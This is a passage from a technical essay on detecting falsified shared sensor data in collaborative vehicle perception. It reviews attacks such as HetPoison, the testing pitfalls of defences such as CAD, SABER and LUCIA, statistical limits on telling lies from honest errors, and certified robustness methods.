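The ego vehicle still has to choose a speed. Zhang and colleagues also tested how Baidu Apollo, a driving software package, reacted to the false data in their Mcity scenarios. In the right-turn scenario, the invented car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. In the parking scenario, the attack hid the approaching car for 45 frames and failed only in the last five, which was too late, and Apollo reported a collision.

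If the planner treats unknown ground as empty, masking a car can lead to the same accident as an attacker deleting it. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* includes a simulated left turn in which an approaching car is continuously missing from the planner's list of obstacles, and the two cars collide.

The patch at the junction was unknown to the ego vehicle before B and C sent anything. A cautious planner would have slowed down because of the van, and it should do the same when the patch is marked unknown. In the worst case, the ego vehicle then drives as it would without collaborators.

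How slowly the ego vehicle must approach depends on when it can see the patch itself. If the van is 2 metres wide and stands where the earlier calculation put it, the middle of the pedestrian comes into view when the ego vehicle is about 7 metres short of the patch. With half a second to react and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car can stop in that distance from about 20 kilometres per hour. To slow from 50 to 20 kilometres per hour in the 23 metres before the pedestrian comes into view, the ego vehicle has to start braking immediately, at about 3.5 metres per second squared.

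Stopping for every unknown region would be safer still, but it would halt the car at every parked van. It would also let any attacker easily block traffic by creating a conflict or claiming uncertainty. Slowing down instead limits this harm but doesn't remove it.

The planner does not need to know who lied. If $p$ is the probability that someone is on the patch, $H$ the harm of hitting them and $c$ the cost of slowing down, then slowing is worthwhile when

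$$pH > c,$$

assuming that it prevents the collision. If the harm is 10,000 times the cost (an invented ratio), the planner should slow down for any probability above 0.01%.

For the same reason, the planner should not treat a disputed patch the same as one that nobody observed. Suppose that a patch has a 1% chance of containing a pedestrian before any reports, that each detector finds a visible pedestrian 70% of the time, and that B's detector reports one who isn't there 1% of the time. B's report of a pedestrian then multiplies the odds by 70. If C has a clear view and reports nothing, the odds are divided by 3.3, and the probability of a pedestrian is about 18%. A map that records only "unknown" leaves the planner with the initial 1% estimate. CAD's alert preserves part of the distinction between disputed and unobserved patches, provided the planner uses the alert.

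## Testing a method that claims to tell them apart

The 18% probability of a pedestrian behind the van came from invented error rates. A planner would need measured ones, and these depend heavily on how the test is set up. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* reports that the defence LUCIA flagged 27.5% of honest participants before any attack began. By the end of a SOMBRA attack on one object, it flagged only 3.3%, because one conspicuous attacker makes the other senders look more trustworthy by comparison. A test that counted false alarms only during such attacks would therefore have greatly understated how often LUCIA flags honest participants when there is no attack.

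### A test procedure, in order

A test begins with a written definition of the attacker: how many vehicles it controls, whether it aims to delete one pedestrian or corrupt the whole scene, how long the attack lasts, and whether it can falsify fields of view and trust masks as well as detections. The tester should also record how often the attack works without a defense. SABER detected 85.9% of attackers who used one method to delete an object and 48.7% of those who used another, called PGD. But PGD changed the targeted report in only about 64% of the outputs checked, so many of the attackers SABER missed had not changed the report they targeted.

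The tester then builds a separate set of honest cases for each innocent cause of disagreement. The tester could move the van at the junction sideways in steps of 25 centimetres to test blocked views, and have vehicles pass the same parked car from behind and from the side to test viewing angle. *Send Less, Perceive More* (2026), which proposes a way of compressing shared lidar data, varies three other causes one at a time: position error up to 0.4 metres, heading error up to 0.4° and delay up to 400 milliseconds. It measures detection accuracy, but the same settings would work for counting false alarms.

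Combined tests should follow the separate ones, because real errors occur together. One setting in *CoAnchor* combines a delay of 200 milliseconds with position noise of 0.6 metres and heading noise of 0.6°. If a defence fails in a combined test, only the separate tests can show why. For CAD, Zhang and colleagues found that position and heading errors alone lowered detection by 3.1 points and raised false positives by 0.2, so timing was the more serious weakness.

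The alarm threshold has to be set on recordings that aren't used in the test, preferably from other streets. Zhang and colleagues chose the area thresholds for CAD that gave the best result on the curves they reported. Their results show what CAD can achieve with well-chosen thresholds, but thresholds fixed in advance would probably do worse in a new city.

The attack should start only after that, and the attacker should know the defence, including its threshold. An attacker who knows how large a conflict CAD ignores can shift a car's reported position by slightly less, and one who knows how long SABER takes to react can stop before it does.

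Finally, the results need separate rows for cases where zero, one, two, and three or more honest sensors could see the target. In a simulator, the tester can calculate this number from the true positions of all objects, without relying on the senders' claims. If no honest sensor could see the target, a consistency check has no honest observation of it to compare against. If exactly one could, the case resembles the dispute between B and C. A finer breakdown would also count laser returns, since a vehicle that receives only three returns from a pedestrian has barely observed that person.

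### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Honest vehicles rarely miss an object in a well-observed place, so a missing report there is unusual. Where observations are sparse, honest vehicles often miss objects and little contradicts a lie, so honest and dishonest senders get similar scores.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95% of test cases concern well-observed places, where a defence detects 98% of attacks and flags 1% of honest vehicles. The other 5% concern sparsely observed places, where it detects 20% of attacks and flags 15% of honest vehicles. Overall, it detects 94.1% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Despite these good averages, an alarm in a sparsely observed place is weak evidence of an attack, since it multiplies the odds by only 1.3, compared with 98 in a well-observed place.

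Blunt attacks raise the average further. Zhang and colleagues tested CAD against an older attack that tries to cause as many errors as possible. The attack added an average of 56 false boxes per frame, and CAD raised an alarm in every attacked frame. This result doesn't show whether CAD would detect a single extra pedestrian.

Scores for the whole scene can also barely change when there is a serious fault. *CoopOcc* (2026) combines data from several vehicles into a three-dimensional map of occupied space. In a test that delayed the collaborators' data by up to one second, the overlap between predicted and true occupied space stayed between 76.46% and 76.57%. With a one-second delay, the data would show a car moving at 15 metres per second 15 metres behind its true position. Most occupied space presumably belongs to things that don't move, so misplaced cars hardly affect the score. A second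 score, which also checks what kind of object occupies each place, fell only from 62.75% to 60.29%.

As with MADE and STTrust, it helps to compare CP-uniGuard with software that rejects every message. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests of CP-uniGuard, such software would achieve 92% of the best possible score.

### What the benchmarks contain

CP-GuardBench was the first dataset made for training software to recognise malicious senders from the features they send. Hu and colleagues built it for CP-Guard+, producing 42,200 labelled examples from 9,000 frames of the simulated dataset V2X-Sim. They used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Scenes have three to six participants, most often four, and on average 18% are attackers. The dataset includes five attack methods in roughly equal shares. Four calculate which changes to the features will cause the most errors, and the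 fifth adds random noise.

This suits a test of whether software can recognise tampered features. It is less suitable for separating lies from honest disagreement:

- The attacks try to damage detections throughout the scene, and none deletes one chosen pedestrian.
- The procedure for generating the data has no step that adds position errors, delays or extra blocked views to the honest examples.
- The attackers do not adapt to the detector, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.
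- The paper gives only the proportions of the split. If frames from the same scene are in both the training and test data, the classifier may already know the street.

The published rates imply that about one in five test cases was an attack. CP-Guard+'s precision (the share of its alarms that were real attacks) was 99.6% in that test, and would therefore be lower in traffic where attacks are rare.

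The test on unfamiliar attacks, in which Hu and colleagues left one attack method out of training at a time, also has a problem. At the second-weakest attack strength, all five rows are identical to those from training on every method. Those rows average 97.4% detection, but the table lists their average as 92.9%. It is therefore unclear how well CP-Guard+ handles an unfamiliar attack at that strength.

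Other datasets fill some of the gaps. Adv-OPV2V, by Zhang and colleagues, has attacks on single vehicles, but all the targets are within 30 metres of the victim, where honest vehicles cover nearly all the area. *RCP-Bench* (Du, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests collaborative detectors under honest faults such as bad weather and malfunctioning sensors. Running a defence on such data would show how often it mistakes a faulty sensor for an attacker.

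### A practical attack on mixed fleets

In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (September 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested fleets whose vehicles have different sensors and neural networks. These vehicles cannot combine their features directly, so a translation step first converts the features into a common form. The study tests five systems that do this in different ways, on a mixed-sensor version of OPV2V and the real recordings of V2X-Real.

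Earlier attacks on shared features calculate a new change for every frame, which requires the true positions of the objects and repeated access to the victim's model. The new attack, HetPoison, uses a neural network trained in advance on a copy of the perception system. On the road, this network takes the messages that vehicles broadcast as input and produces the altered message in about 2 milliseconds. The strongest per-frame attack in the comparison took 2.3 to 28.6 seconds per frame, when only 100 milliseconds were available.

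All the attacks were designed to delete as many objects as possible, under the same limit on how far they could change each value. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on the simulated data.

| System | No attack | Random noise | Usual per-frame attack | Strongest per-frame attack | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 86.6% | 74.4% | 82.2% | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| STAMP | 89.9% | 71.6% | 72.7% | 13.6% | 6.3% |
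| CodeFilling | 87.6% | 87.3% | 84.8% | 80.0% | 70.9% |
| GenComm | 88.0% | 87.7% | 78.5% | 36.9% | 76.8% |
| UniTrans | 88.2% | 86.6% | 29.9% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

On V2X-Real, with a lidar on the vehicle and another at the roadside, HetPoison lowered AP for vehicles from 74.4% to 29.0% with HEAL and from 72.0% to 34.0% with STAMP.

The usual attack did less damage to HEAL and STAMP than random noise did. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the attack's step size, which it sets from the average over the whole feature grid. Because most of the grid is empty background, the steps are too small for the few values that matter. The attack also targets fewer than 1% of the values in the message, and even if it changes those, the neighbouring cells still produce a box for the object. HetPoison changes the neighbouring cells as well.

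The usual attack lowers HEAL's AP by about 4 points, but a better attack lowers it by 67. Good results against a weak attack are therefore poor evidence that a system is robust or that a defence works.

Wang and colleagues also ran HetPoison against two published defences. The next table shows the share of objects the attack removed, first among all objects the system had detected, then among those only collaborators could observe.

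| System and defence | All objects | Objects only collaborators could observe |
|---|---|---|
| HEAL, no defence | 75.6% | 89.1% |
| HEAL, ROBOSAC | 26.2% | 85.5% |
| HEAL, LUCIA | 40.4% | 69.1% |
| STAMP, no defence | 91.2% | 88.0% |
| STAMP, ROBOSAC | 15.4% | 97.8% |
| STAMP, LUCIA | 32.5% | 66.3% |

ROBOSAC is the better defence by the measure in the first column, but it protects almost none of the objects that the ego vehicle needs help detecting. With STAMP, more of these objects disappear under ROBOSAC than without a defence, probably because ROBOSAC also rejects honest collaborators that had detected them. LUCIA protects somewhat more of them, but false boxes rise from 4.2 per frame in normal operation to about 5.5.

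LUCIA's result also depends on whether the attacker trains altered features to resemble honest ones. HetPoison includes a training term for this. With LUCIA running, the attack on STAMP removed 32.5% of objects when trained with the term but only 2.0% without it, so testing only the version without the term would have made LUCIA look almost perfect.

The study's main results assume that the attacker trained on a copy of the victim's model. Training on HEAL worked nearly as well against STAMP, but no attack trained on another system had much effect on CodeFilling. The permitted changes are also large, since random noise of the same size lowers HEAL's score by 12 points. HetPoison is therefore a crude attack, though a fast one, and the study doesn't test false reports about a single pedestrian.

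### From the simulator to the road

Real recordings contain more honest errors than simulated data, which makes attacks harder to separate from normal operation. Liu and colleagues tested TrustFlip on both kinds of data and compared the test object with an ordinary car in each. The table shows the results for MATE with the PointPillars detector.

| | OPV2V (simulated) | V2X-Real (real recordings) |
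|---|---|---|
| Victim missed the ordinary car | 9.16% | 33.26% |
| Victim missed the test object | 90.81% | 78.02% |
| MATE penalised the victim, ordinary car | 12.93% | 27.78% |
| MATE penalised the victim, test object | 87.76% | 55.16% |

In simulation, MATE penalised the victim 6.8 times as often when the test object was present. On real recordings, the factor was only 2.0.

Noise narrows the gap between results with and without an attack. In noisy recordings, the other vehicles sometimes miss the test object too, or the software matches their reports to the wrong object. Either error interrupts the evidence that MATE accumulates against the victim. Meanwhile, ordinary errors about other objects count against the victim even when there is no attack.

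The attack succeeds less often on real roads, but MATE also penalises more than twice as many honest vehicles there in normal operation. The lower figure of 55.16% therefore does not mean that MATE performs better on real roads.

MADE, which judges each frame separately, changed much less. With Attentive Fusion, it penalised the victim in 52.1% of attacked cases and 9.9% of clean cases in simulation, and in 44.4% and 9.3% on real recordings. This fits the explanation that noise disrupts how MATE accumulates evidence. But MADE also sets its threshold on honest data, so its false-positive rate would stay steady anyway if Liu and colleagues recalibrated it for each dataset.

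Even the V2X-Real test is partly simulated, because Liu and colleagues calculated the laser returns from the test object and inserted them into the recordings. They also built two full-size prototypes and scanned them on a closed road. As intended, a detector missed both from behind and recognised a vehicle from the side. This confirms the physical principle, but because everything was stationary, it doesn't show how often the attack would work in traffic.

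### How many honest cases are enough

If a defence raises no false alarm in $n$ independent honest cases, its true false-positive rate $p$ could still be above zero. The probability of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 independent cases is just under 5%. Zero false alarms in that many cases therefore supports a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. When there are no false alarms in $n$ cases, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$. With one false alarm in 3,000 cases, the limit rises to 0.16%.

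Even at a rate of 0.1%, software that runs ten checks a second raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

Consecutive frames are not independent cases. At ten frames per second, 3,000 of them cover five minutes of driving, perhaps past the same few parked vans. If the data consist of sequences of $m$ frames and the correlation between any two results in a sequence is $\rho$, the effective number of cases is roughly

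$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With ten-frame sequences and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 frames count as about 545 independent cases, and the upper limit is 0.55%. If all ten frames always give the same result, there are only 300 independent cases and the limit rises to 1%. If each of OPV2V's 73 scenes counts as one case, a defence that raised no false alarm in any of them could still raise one in up to 4% of similar scenes.

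Overlapping test cases cause the same problem. The 688 cases used to test SABER come from windows that start ten frames apart, and the main test uses the first 20 frames of each, so neighbouring windows share half the frames used. A tester can allow for this by treating everything recorded in one scene as a single draw when calculating the uncertainty.

### A checklist for reading a claim

Headline figures often leave out most of the information needed to judge a method. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System Achieved up to 96 Percent* (2026) summarises a study that used 278 pairs of vehicle trajectories from one site in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 96% is the accuracy of live detection for one kind of attack, which interferes with timing. The summary gives neither a false-positive rate nor the share of cases that were attacks.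 If 4% of cases were attacks, software that never raised an alarm would also be 96% accurate.

These questions help to judge such a claim:

- Did the attacker falsify one object or disturb the whole scene, and how often did the attack work without a defence?
- Did the attacker know the defence and its threshold?
- Did the threshold come from recordings that the test did not use?
- What is the false-positive rate with no attacker present, and did the honest cases include blocked views, different angles, position errors and delays?
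- How do the results change with the number of honest sensors that could see the target?
- Would a defence that rejected every message have scored about as well?
- How many separate scenes, as opposed to frames, did the test include, and did any come from real roads?

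## Why no method comes with a certificate

A test covers only the attacks and streets that somebody tried. A certificate would cover the rest as well, because it is a proof that a stated error cannot occur, or occurs at most at a stated rate, for every attack within a defined class. For software that decides who is lying, the proof needs two parts. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the attacks it covers and $\mathcal{B}$ the honest conditions, such as blocked views, position errors up to 0.2 metres and delays up to 100 milliseconds. The certificate would promise

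$$\Pr_a(\text{attacker blamed}) \ge 1-\beta \;\text{ for every } a\in\mathcal{A}, \qquad \Pr_b(\text{honest vehicle blamed}) \le \alpha \;\text{ for every } b\in\mathcal{B}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest share of attacks the software may miss, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of honest vehicles it may flag as attackers.

Either promise is easy to keep alone, because software can catch every attack by blaming every vehicle, or avoid blaming an honest vehicle by blaming none. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a detector of doctored images can trivially catch every attack by warning about every image.

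No known method for collaborative perception guarantees limits on both false alarms and missed attacks. MADE limits false alarms but not missed attacks. SABER's theorem covers both, but only under assumptions that honest vehicles can violate, and it limits only the false alarms that SABER adds to MATE's. In tests reported in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, MATE flagged 22% to 28% of honest participants before any attack began.

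### One witness, two explanations

Suppose C drives away from the junction, so that only B can see the patch behind the van, and B reports a pedestrian. Either the pedestrian is there and B is honest, or the patch is empty and B has fabricated a report identical to the one it would have sent if someone were there. The ego vehicle's own sensors record the same thing in both cases, because the van hides the patch from them.

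Any test is a rule that turns the received data into an alarm or no alarm. The data are the same for this lie and the matching honest report, so the rule gives the same result for both, or the same probability of an alarm if it involves chance. The detection rate for the lie therefore equals the false-positive rate for the honest report, and software that catches 90% of such lies also flags 90% of the matching honest reports. Better software cannot change this, because it is true of every rule.

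The argument requires B to produce a convincing message, which an insider can do because it has a real sensor and a working copy of the perception software. It can replay a recording of a real pedestrian, or insert a pedestrian into its current scan and run the software on the result. Watching B for longer doesn't help if B can invent a plausible sequence. To delete a pedestrian, B only needs to send the message that an empty patch would have produced.

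When the ego vehicle is about 7 metres short of the patch, it can see for itself whether anybody is standing there. An empty patch could lower its trust in B at the next junction, although an honest detector error would look the same, and a real pedestrian might have walked away. Either way, the ego vehicle had to choose its speed before it could check B's report, because of the verification asymmetry that Lin and colleagues describe.

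### A limit on every test

With more witnesses, honest and dishonest situations produce different data at least some of the time. The total variation distance measures how different they are. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the ego vehicle receives data $x$ in an honest situation, and $Q(x)$ the probability under attack, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_S\,|Q(S)-P(S)| = \tfrac12\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|,$$

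where $S$ can be any set of possible data. It is 0 if the two situations always look alike and 1 if no data can come from both.

A test picks out one such set, namely the data that raise an alarm. Its detection rate $d$ is $Q(S)$ and its false-positive rate $f$ is $P(S)$, so

$$d - f \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Suppose other witnesses have established beyond doubt that the pedestrian is there and that C has a clear view. An honest C misses the person in 10% of frames, while a lying C always deletes the person. The distance for one frame is ½(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.9. A test that flags every omission reaches this limit, with a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Certifying a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would require a distance of at least 0.989.

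More frames can increase the distance if honest misses are independent across frames. An honest C omits the pedestrian three times in a row only 0.1% of the time, so the distance rises to 0.999. But if 5% of honest vehicles would miss this pedestrian for the whole encounter, perhaps because the pedestrian is wearing dark clothing, the distance cannot exceed 0.95 however long the ego vehicle waits.

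The attacker also influences $Q$. If C deletes the pedestrian in a random 30% of frames, the distance for one frame drops to 0.2. Since a certificate covers every attack and every honest condition on its two lists, the pair that is hardest to tell apart sets the limit. A single attack that exactly reproduces honest behaviour reduces the limit to zero. Reprocessing the same data cannot raise it, but new data might, for instance from another sensor with a view of the patch.

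### What extra witnesses buy

The simplest way to use additional sensors is a majority vote. Suppose three sensors have a pedestrian in view, one is compromised and reports nothing, and each honest sensor independently misses the pedestrian 10% of the time. The majority is right only if both honest sensors report the pedestrian, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the vote is wrong 19% of the time.

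| Sensors in view | How many lie | Chance that the majority misses a real pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 19.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 27.1% |
| 7 | 1 | 1.6% |

With five sensors, one of them compromised, the vote fails if at least two of the four honest sensors miss the person. Adding two honest sensors therefore cuts the error from 19% to about 5%, but a second compromised sensor raises it above 19%.

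In the three-sensor case, nearly all the errors occur when one honest sensor detects the pedestrian and the other misses, which happens in 18% of cases. The attacker and the mistaken sensor then outvote the only correct one. Software that treats the minority as the attacker would therefore flag the vehicle that reported correctly.

The 10% miss rate is also optimistic. Liu and colleagues found that a single vehicle missed an ordinary car 33% of the time on the real recordings in V2X-Real. At that rate, a majority vote among three vehicles, one of which sends false reports, would be wrong in about 55% of cases.

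All these figures assume that honest sensors fail independently. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (Ratasich, Platzer and colleagues, 2019) describes a small robot for which this assumption fails. Its monitor compares five estimates of the distance to the nearest obstacle. Three of them depend on the same lidar, so a lidar fault corrupts all three, and a majority vote would accept the wrong distance.

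Sensors on different vehicles can fail for the same reason. Rain can affect all their lidars, and vehicles with the same detector may all miss a pedestrian in a dark coat. Suppose such a cause makes every honest sensor miss the pedestrian in 5% of cases, and independent misses bring each sensor's total to 10%. With five sensors, one of them lying, the majority is wrong 6.5% of the time, slightly more than the 5.2% expected if all errors were independent. With 21 sensors, one of them lying, independent errors would mislead the majority in fewer than one case in 100,000, but the shared cause keeps its error rate at 5%. A certificate based on counting witnesses would therefore need a limit on shared errors, and a single sensor's miss rate does not show how often several miss together.

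Even unlimited witnesses could establish only whether the pedestrian is there, not why C left the pedestrian out. In the earlier example, the other witnesses had removed all doubt about the pedestrian, but the distance between an honest C and a lying one was still only 0.9.

### Guarantees for a single measurement

Sensor theory has guarantees that hold even when attackers falsify some readings. They usually apply to one number that every sensor measures, such as the distance to the car ahead.

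In interval fusion, each of $n$ sensors reports a range of possible values. Marzullo's method assumes that at most $f$ sensors are faulty. It finds every value that lies in at least $n-f$ of the ranges and returns the span from the lowest such value to the highest. The true value lies in the range of every non-faulty sensor, and there are at least $n-f$ of those, so it must lie within the span.

Suppose two honest sensors place the pedestrian 29.6 to 30.4 metres and 29.9 to 30.7 metres away, while an attacker reports 30.6 to 31.4. With $f$ = 1, a value has to lie in at least two of the three ranges. The values from 29.9 to 30.4 and from 30.6 to 30.7 do, so the result runs from 29.9 to 30.7. The attacker has stretched it by 30 centimetres but cannot exclude the true value.

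The guarantee assumes that the range from a working sensor always contains the true value. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar, 2022) states this assumption explicitly for its own model. But an honest detector that misses the pedestrian has no range to send, and an honest vehicle whose heading error is larger than it estimates sends a range in the wrong place. The method can count both as faulty, but each then uses up part of the allowance $f$. The paper also uses "faulty" for both malfunction and hostile interference, so finding a faulty sensor would not show whether anyone had tampered with it.

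Yang and Lv (2021), in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, replace the ranges with single readings. A vehicle has $N$ sensors that measure the distance to the vehicle in front, and an attacker can change up to $q$ of the readings to any value. Which sensors are attacked may change from moment to moment. The method takes every group of $N-q$ sensors, calculates the group's average, and measures how far the group's furthest reading is from that average. It then uses the average of the group for which this distance is smallest. If fewer than half the sensors are under attack and honest noise never exceeds $\nu$, the result is off by at most $3\nu$.

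The bound holds even when the method keeps the attacked sensor and leaves out an honest one. Suppose the true distance is 30 metres, the noise limit is 0.2 metres, two honest sensors read 29.8 and 30.2, and the attacker makes a third report 30.5. The two honest readings each differ from their average by 0.2 metres, but 30.2 and 30.5 differ from theirs by only 0.15. The method therefore picks the second pair and returns their average, 30.35 metres. The error is 0.35 metres, which is within the guaranteed 0.6.

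Yang and Lv also give algorithms for finding the attacked sensors, and these require a known noise limit. Even with a known limit, they cannot always identify the attacked sensor. In the example, readings of 29.8 and 30.5 are too far apart to both come from unattacked sensors, but 30.2 is compatible with either. The data fit either an attack on the third sensor with a true distance of 30 metres or an attack on the first with a true distance of 30.3.

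The requirement that fewer than half the sensors be under attack comes from the same kind of argument as the one about B. An attacker who controls half of them can create readings that would also occur with a different true distance and an attack on the other half. Yang and Lv prove that no method can recover the distance in that case. If there are only two sensors, as with B and C, an attacker who controls one already controls half.

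Both guarantees assume that all the sensors measure the same object. In collaborative perception, the software first has to decide which reports describe the same object, and whether a vehicle that reported nothing could see the object at all. Neither guarantee covers this step, which causes most of the trouble at the junction.

### Telling faults from attacks

Engineers of industrial control systems also need to tell attacks from faults when a reading looks wrong. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 researchers and plant engineers. Eighteen said they had adopted no measure for telling an attack from a fault, or had never come across even a nearly robust algorithm for it. In a test system for water distribution, a statistical detector did not distinguish a deliberate leak from a leak-like fault. The distinction matters because a suspected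 attack can shut a plant for hours, while operators often handle a fault with the process still running.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a 2015 attempt to detect attacks among transient faults, short-lived ones such as wrong satellite positions inside a tunnel. It gives each sensor a model of the faults that can occur. Suppose the model allows a sensor three bad readings in any ten. If the model is right, a fourth bad reading in those ten proves an attack, and an honest sensor never raises an alarm.

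The 2015 method's results depend on that model. A detector that keeps missing a dark car exceeds the limit of three wrong readings in ten and looks like an attacker, while an attacker who falsifies only three readings in ten stays within it. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the method does not cover permanent faults or an attacker who imitates a transient fault. It also needs several sensors that measure the same quantity.

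One suggestion is that attacks might differ from faults in other ways, such as lasting longer. That is doubtful for perception, where a sensor's view can stay blocked for longer than an attack lasts. Looking beyond the sensor readings to the network traffic is more promising, since someone who alters messages in transit may leave traces there. But an insider who falsifies data before signing them leaves no such trace.

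### Why certified masking does not transfer

Image recognition has certificates against one kind of attack, the adversarial patch. This is a small printed area, such as a sticker, that an attacker designs to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker may choose any pattern and position, but the patch can't exceed a given size.

PatchCleanser, the best-known defence of this type, masks parts of the image so that at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is. It first classifies the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, the answer is safe, because one of them came from an image with the patch hidden. If they disagree, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to each image that gave a minority answer, trying each mask in turn. It accepts the minority answer only if none of these second masks changes it. Otherwise it keeps the majority answer.

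The certificate comes from testing a clean image under every pair of masks. If the classifier is right under every pair, no patch of the permitted size can change the final answer. A wrong minority answer fails when the second mask covers the patch. If the majority is wrong, the image with the patch covered is in the minority, and the classifier labels it correctly under every second mask.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used 36 masks, singly and in pairs (666 combinations), to defend images of German traffic signs against patches covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinary small network, a mask near the border caused errors in about 3% of images, but each of the four masks over the centre caused errors in 50% to 59%. Those four masks hid the digits on speed limit signs, without which the signs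 for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. None of the 651 speed limit images received a certificate.

Training on masked images, with a larger network, raised certified accuracy over all sign types from 4.8% to 60.0% and accuracy under actual patch attacks from 74.6% to 85.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Such training can teach a network to use what remains visible around a mask, but it cannot restore digits that the mask hides completely.

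One could apply the same idea to vehicles by leaving out senders instead of parts of an image. With five collaborators, the ego vehicle would run fusion 15 times, leaving out a different sender or pair of senders each time. If the result were right every time, no single liar could change it. But at the junction, leaving out B removes the pedestrian, just as a mask over the digits removes the speed limit. The method could therefore certify only objects that enough other vehicles can detect. In the HetPoison tests, Wang and colleagues found that published defences were also worst at protecting objects visible only to collaborators.

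A second obstacle is that PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and its correct label, so it describes how the classifier would perform on images like those in the test set. A car on the road has neither the clean image nor the label. Certified detection partly addresses this problem by guaranteeing that if a clean image meets certain conditions, every harmful patched version of it will trigger a warning. HiCert, the method by Zhou and colleagues, reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy on a large image dataset from 9.1% to 0.1%, for patches covering 2% of the image. It warns whenever the classifier gives a different label or has low confidence on a masked version of the image. Its guarantee covers only missed attacks and doesn't limit how often clean images trigger warnings.

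Faster versions need equally strict assumptions about the attacker. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masking instead of two, but it assumes a single rectangular patch of known size, whereas a dishonest collaborator can alter its whole message.

### Certificates for models with several inputs

Some certificates cover models that combine a camera with a depth sensor, a setup that looks closer to collaborative perception. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) draws many small random samples from each input, classifies each one with the model, and takes the most common answer. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most samples contain none of them, so the attack can change only a minority of the votes.

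Let $n_i$ be the number of elements in input $i$, $k_i$ the number in each sample, and $r_i$ the number that the attacker may change. If $p_A$ is a lower limit on the winning answer's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper limit on the runner-up's share, the answer cannot change when

$$p_A-p_B \ge 2\left(1-\prod_i \frac{\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}\right),$$

apart from small rounding terms. The product is the share of samples that contain no altered element. Suppose a camera image and a depth image have 10,000 pixels each, the method samples 50 from each, and the attacker changes ten in each. About 90% of the samples are then untouched, and the winner needs a lead of 19 percentage points.

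If one of the inputs is a message from a dishonest collaborator, the attacker may change all of it. The product then becomes zero and the winner needs a lead of 200 points, which is impossible. The MMCert paper also distinguishes between an answer that is certifiably stable, meaning that the attack cannot change it but it may still be wrong, and one that is also correct.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify that a car's combined camera and lidar system will still find the vehicle in front if that vehicle turns or moves within set limits. Their method tests a grid of angles or distances, adds random noise to the inputs many times, and takes the median result. For any position between the tested ones, the median confidence is at least as high as the lowest $\underline{q}$-percentile at the tested positions, where

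$$\underline{q} = \Phi(-s), \qquad s^2 = \left(\frac{M_x}{\sigma_x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{M_p}{\sigma_p}\right)^2.$$

$M_x$ and $M_p$ are the largest changes in the camera and lidar data between any position and the nearest tested one, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ are the noise levels, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $s$ equals 1, the guarantee uses the 16th percentile. If $s$ equals 5, the guarantee uses the lowest 0.00003% and is almost worthless. In simulation, certified detection reached 100% for rotations in the best case. The certificate covers movements of a real vehicle that both sensors record, so it does not cover a message that reports an invented vehicle.

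The survey *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes adding such noise to shared features, which keeps the combined result consistent for any change to them up to a certain limit. It rightly lists telling a genuine observation from a malicious or faulty signal as a separate problem. Suppose a pedestrian's presence, real or invented, changes the features B sends by less than the limit. If the certificate holds for the empty scene, the combined result must stay the same, so the ego vehicle ignores the pedestrian in either case.

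### What could make a certificate possible

The closest thing to a two-sided guarantee in robotics is for a single robot. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) protects a robot that turns camera images and instructions in everyday language into movements. At each step, the software masks part of the image, calculates a movement, and accepts it only if adding any second mask barely changes it. For any attacker's patch up to a given size, an accepted movement is therefore close to one that the robot would have calculated from a clean image with the patch area covered.

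The second promise is that the software rejects a clean run, meaning one without an attack, with probability at most $\alpha$. It relies on the same kind of calibration as MADE. Lu and colleagues score $n$ clean runs by how much the masks disturb them and set the tolerance at the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, which requires at least 999 runs for $\alpha$ = 0.1%. As with MADE, new runs must come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Since $\alpha$ limits only the average rejection rate over those conditions, the rate could be much higher in a rare one, such as when an object is half hidden.

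Even these two guarantees do not ensure that the robot completes its task. To show that it does, Lu and colleagues have to assume that the robot would also succeed with the masked images. The method works only because the image usually contains enough information outside the patch. At the junction, the equivalent information would come from another vehicle with a view of the pedestrian.

A trusted starting point can replace some of those witnesses. PRBI, the method by Yu and colleagues, assumes that the first frame is correct. This let it identify all the attackers in its tests even when four out of five vehicles were malicious, although honest sensors normally need to be in the majority. But a pedestrian who steps out later is not in the first frame, so that frame can't be used to check B's report.

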